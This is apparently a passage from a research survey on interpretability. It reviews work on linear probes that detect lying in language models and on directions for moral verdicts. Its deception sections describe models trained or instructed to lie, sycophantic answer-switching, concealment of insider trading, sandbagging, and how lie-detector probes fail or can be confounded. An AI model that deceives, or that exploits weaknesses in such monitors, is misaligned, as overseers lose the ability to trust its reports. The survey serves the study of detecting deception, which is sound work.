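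Most work on lie detection reports AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen honest case scores higher than a randomly chosen dishonest one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every dishonest case scores higher than every honest one. Our probe's AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights, so it is useless by this measure. The honest cases score w₁ + w₂ + c and c, and the dishonest ones score w₁ + c and w₂ + c. Both pairs of scores have the same midpoint, so one pair lies inside the other or coincides with it.

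A linear probe can identify honesty if the hidden states also contain a direction for the product ab, because 1 − a − b + 2ab equals 1 in both honest cases and 0 in both dishonest ones. Some nonlinear step in the model must have computed this product. The proof therefore allows an honesty direction, but that direction cannot be a linear combination of a belief direction and an assertion direction.

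Models may compute such combinations even when the combinations have no obvious use. In the forum discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read the exclusive or (XOR) of unrelated features, such as whether a sentence began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". The XOR is true when exactly one of the two features is present. A reader who tried something similar on another model got above 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR, which a probe can reach by getting three of the four cases right. Another reader suggested that a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, which would leave a difference that a probe could detect.

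A more natural candidate for honesty is the model's evaluation of its own sentence. If a model believes that the Moon landing happened but writes that it was staged, the sentence contradicts the model's belief. A feature for "this sentence is false" would already combine the belief with the assertion. A truth direction, read on the model's own words, might then detect lies, provided the model evaluates sentences it writes the same way as sentences it reads.

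### Early truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a direction in LLaMA-2 models given simple statements like "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." To find where a model might represent it, they first gave the 13-billion-parameter version a false statement about Chicago, then replaced its hidden states one at a time with those from a true statement about Toronto. The model's answer changed when they replaced states at the city's name, at the end of the prompt, or at the statement's last word and full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole statement.

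Directions found at these positions transferred across subjects. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets, so the models represented more than plausibility. Marks and Tegmark also tested negated and combined statements, and the results were less uniform.

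They then steered the models on the Spanish statements. A score of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones, or the reverse. With directions learned from cities in the 13B model, the difference of means scored 0.77 for making false statements look true and 0.90 for the opposite. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although its probes classified the statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the two methods scored about the same. The difference of means for likely and unlikely text also steered the 13B model well (0.70 and 0.54), so a direction that changes a model's true/false judgments doesn't necessarily represent truth.

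Learning a truth direction is useful to a model if true statements tend to appear near other true statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data of this kind. It first memorized individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved its predictions of later text. On this account, the direction helps predict whether more falsehoods will follow, so it might respond to a speaker's reliability as well as a sentence's truth.

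None of this work examined lying, and Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded both deception and falsehoods given on request, such as answering "Paris is in Egypt" when asked for a wrong answer.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

By 2025 the evidence on truth directions seemed contradictory because some probes transferred widely and others failed after small changes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both findings are right because models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work everywhere to those that work on one subject.

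They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor) and ethical. In the ethical set, the user describes an act and the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The label records whether the reply fits the act. "This is wrong" is true of perjury and false of honest testimony, so if both replies were equally common for both kinds of act, a probe that detected only bad conduct would do no better than chance.

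In the chat model Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others, so a direction learned from facts or definitions also separates fitting moral verdicts from unfitting ones. The probes also transferred to some existing deception tests, in which models conceal insider trading or deliberately underperform.

They failed on two kinds of lie. The sycophantic lies came from multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answer, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favored a different option. The model switched to that option in 8.5% of cases, and they counted each switch as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same expert favored the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both examples, which differed only in whether it had changed its answer.

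The other set began with the request "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Since the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues labelled false statements as honest and true ones as lies. This use of "lies" is contestable, because under Ren and colleagues' definition a speaker who says what it believes is not lying.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these two sets. The result hardly changed when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, which removed any sycophantic lies that happened to be true because the original answer was wrong. The format may have contributed to the low score, since a reply such as "I believe the best answer is (D)" is unlike a plain statement of fact. Probes trained on the set with inverted expectations scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so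 they tended to rank falsehoods above truths.

One probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. It could have done so without any common representation, although Ying and colleagues take its success as proof that a general direction exists and that narrow training data fail to find it. Suppose that honest and dishonest states are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for sycophancy, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) for facts. The two directions are at right angles, so a probe trained on one doesn't transfer to the other, but a probe along their sum, (1, 1), separates honest from dishonest states perfectly in both cases.

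#### A cosine that predicts transfer

The ordinary cosine between most pairs of truth probes was near zero, even for definitional and empirical truth, where a probe for one scored 0.99 on the other. Hidden states explain the mismatch. In these data they vary along fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192, and the ordinary cosine gives all the others equal weight. Ying and colleagues replace it with the Mahalanobis cosine,

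cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. For example, let w_A = (1, 2) and w_B = (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, which suggests that the probes disagree. But if the states have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the new measure is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4) = 0.92. The probes differ only along an axis on which the states barely vary.

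Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), against 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is partly expected from how the measure is defined. It divides the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data by the product of their standard deviations, so it is the correlation between the scores. If one probe separates the test set almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores closely track it will do well too. The measure also needs labelled examples from the test domain, so it can't predict transfer to a kind of lie for which no examples have been collected. It matters most for interpreting older results, because an ordinary cosine near zero between two truth probes does not show that a model has two unrelated notions of truth.

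#### What post-training changes

Sycophancy was closer to the other kinds of truth before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. Probes for the other kinds, excluding the ethical set, scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models flatter users more. The evidence is correlational, and in two Qwen models the shift appeared only with more strongly constrained probes. Even the base models' scores were too low for reliable detection.

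#### General directions and specific ones

To find directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked well on one dataset and near chance on the rest. In a separate test, after they erased all the linear information about one kind of truth, probes for another kind still worked perfectly on their own data but transferred to only some other datasets, as one would expect if different kinds of truth share different subsets of directions.

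The general direction worked best as a probe across domains, but it was worse for steering than directions specific to one dataset. On 1,024 factual questions, Ying and colleagues measured how far Llama-8B preferred the correct answer to a wrong one of the same type. Steering with the dataset-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The sycophancy direction lowered them further. These effects are small, and the questions tested the model's knowledge, not its willingness to lie.

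### Probes that follow the instruction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained deception probes by contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives their AUROC on unseen strategic deception as 0.96 to 0.999. But a probe trained this way may learn to detect the instruction rather than the deception. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes a related problem in two models that judged factual statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, the probes followed the answer the model was supposed to give, rather than the truth, when the instructions called for deception.

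Jayabahu uses a game to show how this can happen. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Listener | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the truth bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a researcher who trains a probe only on these cases can't tell which one it has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to exactly 1, and a score near 0 for the truth bit means a score near 1 for the prescribed answer.

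Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. At the last layer, a probe trained on allies alone scored 0.006 for the true bit, but a probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth or learned to hide it. Since the true bit is the XOR of the prescribed answer and the listener's role, the second probe must have used something beyond those two features. The comparison is not entirely fair to the ally-trained probe, which had half as many examples and no labelled lies.

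Only some probes trained on allies reverse. In Llama-3.1-8B, two such probes scored perfectly on allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same cases with rivals. Good results when the model is honest therefore don't show how a probe will perform when the model lies.

Because the prompt states the bit, the mixed probe might only be reading a stored copy. To test this, Jayabahu had the model work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but with the computed bit it stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000. This counts against simple copying, although the model lied less consistently in this version. But steering the reward-trained Gemma along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Gemma model that lied on instruction, the ally-trained direction changed the answers much more than the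 mixed one did, even though it read the truth far worse.

The game also illustrates the proof. When a model plays it perfectly, its honesty depends entirely on the listener's role, so a lie detector could score 1.000 just by detecting the word "rival". That detector would be no use for judging honesty in any other conversation.

#### Lies told in character

When a model plays a character, a lie could be defined by the model's beliefs or by the character's. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Ying and colleagues had instead counted a requested falsehood as honest, so no probe can satisfy both definitions on such a statement.

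In their first test, each answer kept the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could score perfectly by recognizing the character. In the second, they placed both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt. A third test separated truth from obedience. The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, and the model answers either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B include four earlier probes and a new one:

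| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

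In the last test, the first four probes mostly detected obedience instead of truth. For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the prompt orders a wrong answer, so that the true answer is the disobedient one. This design almost directly explains the new probe's perfect score in the last test, but not its score of 0.976 on characters absent from its training data. Here a direction learned from simple statements does detect falsehoods in the model's own words, as one would expect if the model evaluates its own sentences. Other confounders remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the paper's tests for confounders, but only 0.171 on answers that shared a character prompt.

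That probe comes from *Did you lie?* (2026). It reads the hidden state while the model answers a follow-up question about its last message. Asking instead whether the model had been honest, or whether its answer was truthful, made little difference (median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for lying and 0.79 for each of the others). This is expected, since a speaker who says what it believes also thinks its statement is true, and only a better-informed observer can tell an honest mistake from a true statement.

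### Knowledge and persona directions

Another way to avoid learning one dataset's quirks is to build a direction without labelled lies. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the hidden states for each character and found the main axes along which the characters differed. The first axis separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones.

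They then trained probes on only a hidden state's position along the top three axes, and tested each probe on datasets it had not been trained on. In Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, most of these transfer scores were higher than those of probes trained on the whole state, but some scores on the probes' own datasets were lower. They built similar axes for sycophancy, whose five datasets formed two clusters, with good transfer within each cluster and poor transfer between them. Sycophancy may therefore be more than one thing, whether or not it differs from other lies.

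The improvement did not simply carry over to larger models. In *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), probes on the whole state of Llama-3.3-70B had an average transfer AUROC of 0.732, while probes on the three axes had only 0.639. A single persona direction, the average state of deceptive characters minus that of honest ones, reached 0.832, and 0.916 with ten more characters. Persona directions do not improve transfer reliably, however. The wider direction also beat ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma but did worse on Qwen (0.453 against 0.559). In an outside competition with eight readable datasets, it averaged 0.705, below the 0.784 of an ordinary probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions.

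#### The same sentence as lie and truth

A speaker who says "I do not know the answer" is lying only if they know it. Al Zami and colleagues used a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. On the whole dataset, a persona direction built from characters who deny or admit knowledge flagged 88% of Llama's lies but also 95% of the honest denials, so it was responding to the wording of the denials rather than to whether they were lies.

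To find a knowledge direction, they took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They added the same denial as the model's reply to every question, then took the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. Because the replies were identical, only the questions differed between the groups, though they differed in style as well as in whether the model could answer them. They then scored both kinds of direction on lies and honest denials with the same wording, and compared them with 1,000 random directions.

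| Model | Knowledge direction | Best main persona direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

The upper limit is the value that only 2.5% of random directions exceed. The knowledge direction clearly exceeds this limit in Llama and Mistral, and barely exceeds it in Qwen. Gemma had only 34 lies in this test, too few to draw a conclusion. On Llama, an ordinary supervised probe did about as well as the knowledge direction (0.779), so the result is not unique to the new method.

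Al Zami and colleagues also added the knowledge direction to the persona direction. This sum can separate most lies from honest answers in their data because one of the four combinations of knowing and claiming to know is nearly absent. The proof applies when all four are present, since honesty then depends on whether the model's claim about knowing the answer matches its knowledge. Let k be 1 if the model knows the answer and d be 1 if it denies knowing. A lying denial has k + d = 2, while an honest denial and an honest claim to know both have k + d = 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them. The threshold fails for bluffs, in which the model claims knowledge it lacks and k + d = 0, but 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset were denials.

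Over the whole benchmark, the sum ranked lies better than an ordinary probe at the same layer in all four models, by 0.036 to 0.128, although both were near chance on Qwen. On Llama, the sum was no better on average than the persona direction alone. With a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers as lies, the sum detected 38% of Llama's lies and the persona direction detected 47%. The knowledge direction is even less useful when the model knows the answer whether or not it lies. On Gemma, it tended to rank instructed lies as more honest than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.277.

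### One direction, several, or a product

If we score a speaker +1 for believing a claim and −1 for disbelieving it, and +1 for asserting it and −1 for denying it, honesty is the product of the two scores. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues is indirect evidence that hidden states contain something like this product. The probe had to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary conversations, and below them after a request to pretend to be dishonest. No weighted sum of a truth score and a score for the request can do both, because the request would add the same amount to true and false statements and leave their order unchanged. The model must therefore represent some combination of truth and context that a linear probe can read.

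Researchers have not found a single general direction for this combination. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe improved on the baseline AUROC by 0.032. Matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but this figure comes from choosing the matches after seeing the results. "Deceptive to honest" is therefore best described as a combination that can be read along several partly overlapping directions, which differ between kinds of lie.

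It is less clear if any of these directions helps determine whether a model lies. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that success at detecting deception does not always go with success at controlling it. Al Zami and colleagues showed the most direct effect on concealment. They steered Llama along a persona direction in 27 role-play scenarios where it had an unfavorable fact to hide. The rate of disclosure fell from 0.48 to 0.20, while two random directions had no such effect. But the steered answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may have reduced disclosure only by changing how the model spoke.

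## Moral verdicts and moral topics

When a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong", it maps an act to a verdict. Researchers have been looking for a direction behind such answers for some years. Schramowski et al. (2022) reported that language models organize actions in their embedding space in a way that matches human views of right and wrong, and *Representation Engineering* (2023) provided methods for constructing such directions and steering along them. Researchers have looked for sentiment directions too, and Sadeghi and Becker used sentiment and truthfulness to compare directions for reading with directions for steering.

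The example sentence concerns a moral matter, requires a judgment of somebody's conduct, and contains the word "morally". This early work did not separate these three properties, so a direction or component that changes the answer could respond to any of them. Liga and colleagues designed their experiments to tell these possibilities apart. A specifically moral component should affect the answer less when the model judges a rude remark or a risky shortcut. A component for judgment in general should affect the answer equally in all these cases, and one that detects the word "morally" should have no effect when the word is removed.

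### Pairs that differ by one standard

Each test item is a pair of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, with one phrase better than the other by a particular standard. The table gives a shortened example of each kind.

| Standard | Better version | Worse version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child | 80 |
| Prudential | Inspecting the tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent before a trip | 37 |
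| Etiquette | Greeting the host of a party | Avoiding the host of a party | 22 |
| Aesthetic | Trimming a mansion's hedges | Hacking a mansion's hedges | 24 |
| Epistemic | Verifying a surprising statistic | Trusting a surprising statistic | 24 |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after steady rain | The harvest after severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing which kind each was meant to be. Liga and colleagues kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators agreed with them on which version was better and on whether the difference was moral, a matter of some other standard, or unrelated to conduct. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8, compared with 0.2 for the pairs for the other four standards. In the 15 rejected pairs, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one, so the experiment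 leaves out acts that people judge by several standards at once.

Every phrase appears in two main prompts, one ending in "is morally" and one ending in "is". Both begin with the same two sentences, which call a sunny day at the beach good and a flat tire bad, because without them a model would rarely follow a bare "is" with an evaluative word. The score S is the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus the total probability of 14 negative ones. The model's preference is the gap

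gap = S(better version) − S(worse version)

If a model gave the positive words 50% and the negative words 10% after "comforting", and 20% and 30% after "mocking", the gap would be 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5.

The 14 models come from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and have between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Seven are base models and seven are their instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned models received the phrases as plain text to complete, without a chat template.

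### Copying the output of attention heads

The attention term in each layer's update is the work of many separate units, called attention heads. To measure what one head contributes, Liga and colleagues ran the model on the worse version of a pair but replaced that head's output with its output on the better version. The effect of head h is the resulting change in the score:

e_h = S(worse, with h copied from better) − S(worse)

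They then divided the size of each effect by the total over all heads, so that every pair distributes a total of 1 among the heads:

share_h = |e_h| / Σ |e_h′|

An earlier search on 73 other moral pairs found ten apparently moral heads in each model. If they really are moral, their combined share should be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence. The table gives ratios of these shares, averaged over the 14 models.

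| Share of the ten heads on | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs, relative to the other four standards | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| The other four standards, relative to descriptive pairs about things | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| The other four standards, relative to descriptive pairs about people | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The confidence intervals for the first row are 0.92 to 1.07 and 0.84 to 0.96. Without the word "morally", the supposedly moral heads therefore had a slightly smaller share on moral pairs than on the others. Their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads, so they don't just detect the word. With "morally" but without the two opening sentences, the ratio was 1.12. Replacing "morally" with "socially" gave 1.08. No model came close to 1.5, the ratio Liga and colleagues had set in advance as the threshold for a strong moral preference.

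The comparison with descriptive pairs widens the result further. At first the heads seemed to respond somewhat more to conduct than to the quality of a harvest. Liga and colleagues then added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is at issue, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally", the heads had the same share on these as on judged conduct, so at least in that prompt the difference had been between people and things. (Language models, rather than the annotators, checked these extra pairs.)

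Copying shows that a head can change the answer, and removing the head tests whether the model relies on it. In the median model, replacing the output of the ten heads with its average reduced the gap on moral pairs by 23% with the word "morally" and 18% without it. On the other normative pairs, it reduced the gap by 28% and 21%, respectively.

#### Scenarios from outside the experiment

Liga and colleagues had written all the pairs themselves, so they repeated the removal test on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of conduct labelled acceptable or unacceptable. For example, a narrator who trains an enormous dog to shake hands is labelled acceptable, and one who smothers a crying baby is labelled unacceptable. All 14 models gave the acceptable scenarios higher scores, with a median AUROC of 0.89 to 0.93 depending on the prompt. Removing the ten heads reduced the score difference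 between the two classes by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. In 10 to 13 of the models, depending on the prompt, the reduction was larger than for any of 20 random sets.

This is good evidence that the heads matter for phrases other than those used to find them, although more than 60% of the difference survived without them. Their effect also depends on how the model expresses its judgment. When the prompt asked the model to choose between the two versions of a pair, labeled A and B, removing the heads reduced the gap by 24% on moral pairs and 21% on other normative pairs. But this reduction was larger than that from every random set of heads in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs and seven for other normative pairs, and in two instruction-tuned models the gap grew. Some models apparently rely on these heads more to produce words like "good" and "bad" than to choose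 one act over another.

### One direction for every verdict

One head can write different vectors for different inputs, so shared heads don't guarantee a shared direction. Liga and colleagues therefore computed a verdict direction v, which they call the stance direction, as the difference between the means of the better and worse versions.

They computed v from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt for half of the moral and other normative pairs, then added it to the hidden states of the remaining pairs and all the descriptive pairs. At three quarters of the model's depth, adding v once raised the scores by 40 to 240% of a pair's gap, typically 70 to 150%. This happened for all three kinds of pair, with and without "morally", in all 14 models.

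Directions computed separately also agree. The direction from moral pairs alone had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94 with the direction from the other four standards, and the direction from descriptive pairs was nearly as similar (0.62 to 0.88). This is among the better results for any judgment on the test of content independence, since the direction works on new pairs and across standards. It also suggests a general property of being good or bad rather than a specifically moral one, since the same direction raises the scores of harvests, which are not moral matters.

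However, v raises the scores of both versions. Suppose the better version scores 0.3 and the worse one −0.1, a gap of 0.4. Adding enough of v to raise each score by 100% of the gap gives 0.7 and 0.3. The model now favors positive words for both phrases, so its verdict on the worse act has changed, but it still ranks the two acts in the same order.

The direction could also encode the word the model is about to produce rather than approval of the act. The verdict reaches the last token late, at about half of the model's depth without "morally" and two thirds with it, and steering has its strongest effects in even later layers. A direction that only prepared the model to say something positive would produce the same numbers. Zhao and colleagues faced this problem when studying refusal, and used a question to which the agreeable answer meant "harmful". An equivalent test here would make "bad"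 the right word for an acceptable act.

Other measurements fit a shared representation but do not settle that point. In the late layers, neurons' average changes between the two versions of a moral pair correlated at 0.70 to 0.94 with their changes on the other normative pairs. Liga and colleagues also computed a direction from the output words by subtracting the negative answers from the positive ones. Reversing this direction inside Llama-3.2-1B, at three quarters of the model's depth, removed the preference for the better version on all three kinds of pair.

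Transfer to longer text is less certain. A similar verdict direction, taken from the older set of moral pairs at an earlier layer, separated acceptable from unacceptable ETHICS scenarios with an AUROC of only 0.67 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.71 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.2-1B, steering with this direction moved the score about four times as far as steering with a typical random direction, but 3 of 20 random directions had at least half its effect.

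### A separate direction for the moral topic

The models can distinguish theft from rudeness even though they judge both with the same direction. Given five example sentences and then a prompt ending in "is a matter of", the models assigned the highest probability to the annotators' standard 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Without the examples, they did so 54 to 76% of the time.

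A linear classifier identified the standard from the output of the ten heads 83% of the time. It did equally well with ten random heads, so information about the standard is widespread. The ten heads therefore receive information about the kind of verdict, even though they contribute evenly to every kind.

Moral phrases also tend to mention different things from phrases about hedges or statistics, so the classifier might have learned to detect subject matter rather than standards. To check this, Liga and colleagues wrote twin phrases that differ only in who bears the consequence, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs to separate moral from other normative phrases gave the higher moral score to the phrase in which someone else bears the consequence in about 90% of the twins.

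The topic direction is the mean hidden state of moral phrases minus that of the other normative phrases. Adding it to a prompt ending in "is a matter of" raised the probability of words such as "morality" by 6 to 39 percentage points in all 14 models. When the model instead had to judge the phrase, in a prompt without the word "morally", adding the direction lowered the scores of every kind of pair. Its cosine with the verdict direction was between −0.01 and −0.47, so in some models it contained a fair amount of disapproval, even though each moral pair has an acceptable version. One likely reason is that acceptable moral phrases can still mention something bad, as "stealing medicine for a dying child" does.

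The Jacobian lens, described earlier, gives a cleaner test of whether the topic influences the verdict, because it builds its moral direction from words like "morality" instead of from the test pairs. When the prompt didn't include the word "morally", in seven of eight models removing or replacing that direction weakened moral verdicts slightly and other verdicts less or not at all. When the prompt did include it, the effect was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

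The result was similar for neurons in four Llama models. Removing a few hundred neurons that respond differently to moral and other normative pairs lowered the moral gap by 5 to 9%. On the twins, removing them had about the same effect on the child's seatbelt as on the driver's own, so these neurons seem to respond to the kind of situation more than to the moral standard. The models' answers still partly reflect the difference between twins. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the gap was larger when the harm fell on somebody else, and it was never reliably smaller. Which part of the model produces this difference is still unknown.

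### Why earlier searches found moral components

The ten heads had at first seemed specialized for morality because of the controls. Liga and colleagues' original search compared moral pairs ending in "is morally" with descriptive pairs that ended in phrases like "is typically" and had different answer words. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads (86%) had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs, which is implausibly many to specialize in morality.

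Almost everything in the model had a larger effect on the moral pairs than on the controls. The effects of all heads together added up to 3.5 on an average moral pair and 1.6 on a control. A head with an effect of 0.35 on the moral pair and 0.16 on the control therefore accounts for 10% of the total on both, even though its raw effect is about twice as large on the moral pair. Dividing by the total corrects for this difference. When Liga and colleagues replaced the controls with pairs about other standards that also ended in "is morally", the average effect on moral pairs was only 1.03 times as large as on the new controls.

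The word "morally" caused a more serious error in work with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers often name a feature after the text that activates it most. 91 features in one layer of Llama-3.2-1B separated moral from neutral prompts. Liga and colleagues then swapped the last words of the prompts.

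| Phrase | Ending | Mean activation of the 91 features |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Other standard | "morally" | 0.108 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | original neutral ending | 0.001 |

The supposed moral features mostly detect the last word of a phrase. The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 sets of features, which came from seven models. A phrase on a nonmoral topic, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", activated the features at least 70% as strongly as a moral phrase with the same ending. Moral phrases without that ending barely activated them, and moving the moral wording to the front, as in "Morally speaking", activated them hardly more than leaving it out.

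However, null results from these autoencoders are weak evidence. In the original pairs, the autoencoders typically reconstructed only about 4% of the difference between the two versions, so the model could have a feature for the verdict that they did not learn.

A third error comes from choosing components and testing them on the same examples. Each head's contribution varies a little between any two sets of pairs, so the heads that contribute most on one set will seem to favor it. Liga and colleagues measured this effect by selecting heads on moral pairs and, separately, on other normative pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, heads chosen on half of the moral pairs favored the other half by a ratio of 1.04, and heads chosen on the other normative pairs favored unused pairs of that kind by 1.01. Without the word, the ratios were 0.99 and 1.12. Heads chosen on moral pairs had an advantage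 only in the prompt that contained "morally" but lacked the two opening sentences (1.18 against 0.93).

### Moral foundations

Other researchers divide morality into several directions. Most start from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns. These are usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. The theory groups care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. A rival account reduces all moral judgment to the perception of harm.

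#### Foundations against social conventions

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the larger of two recent studies, covers 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It uses about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five moral foundations, most of them written by a language model and reviewed by people. In a typical care scenario, a teenager laughs at a stranger who is struggling with groceries. For each foundation, Yu, Yi and colleagues subtracted the mean hidden state for scenarios about breaches of social convention from the mean for scenarios about that foundation.

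The directions were tested on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. In all seven base models, posts about each foundation scored higher on that foundation's direction than the comparison posts did. Moral foundations are therefore linearly readable before chat training. Chat training then strengthened the separation in some model families and weakened it in others.

Yu and colleagues' results show weaker separation between the foundations than their phrase "highly separable" suggests. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the clearest separation, the average AUROC was 0.66. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they chose the layer for each direction by its performance on the same posts. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14 models, at a distance of 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations.

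The foundations also did not form the two groups that the theory predicts. Sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12.

Yu and colleagues then steered the models while they answered a standard questionnaire on moral priorities, rating each item from 1 to 5. For 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, they found a layer at which the rating rose roughly in proportion to the strength of steering. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slope was 1.42, so an addition one fifth as long as the typical hidden state raised the rating by about 0.28 points. Additions of this size reduced general ability only slightly, lowering scores on a broad knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

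Two features of the design weaken the causal claim. The study searched every layer for the steepest slope that met its criteria for a straight line, but it reports no slopes from the same search with random directions. It also measured only answers to questions about the foundation being steered, so a direction that made the model agree more with everything would pass the test.

A second experiment partly answers that objection. It used a direction from authority to care and a different questionnaire about personal values, with scores adjusted for a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Steering towards care should raise a model's scores for the welfare of others and lower its scores for tradition and conformity. The scores changed in the predicted direction in 76% of 84 cases. On a question about political views, the answers changed in the predicted direction in only 4 of 14 models.

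#### Six probes against neutral text

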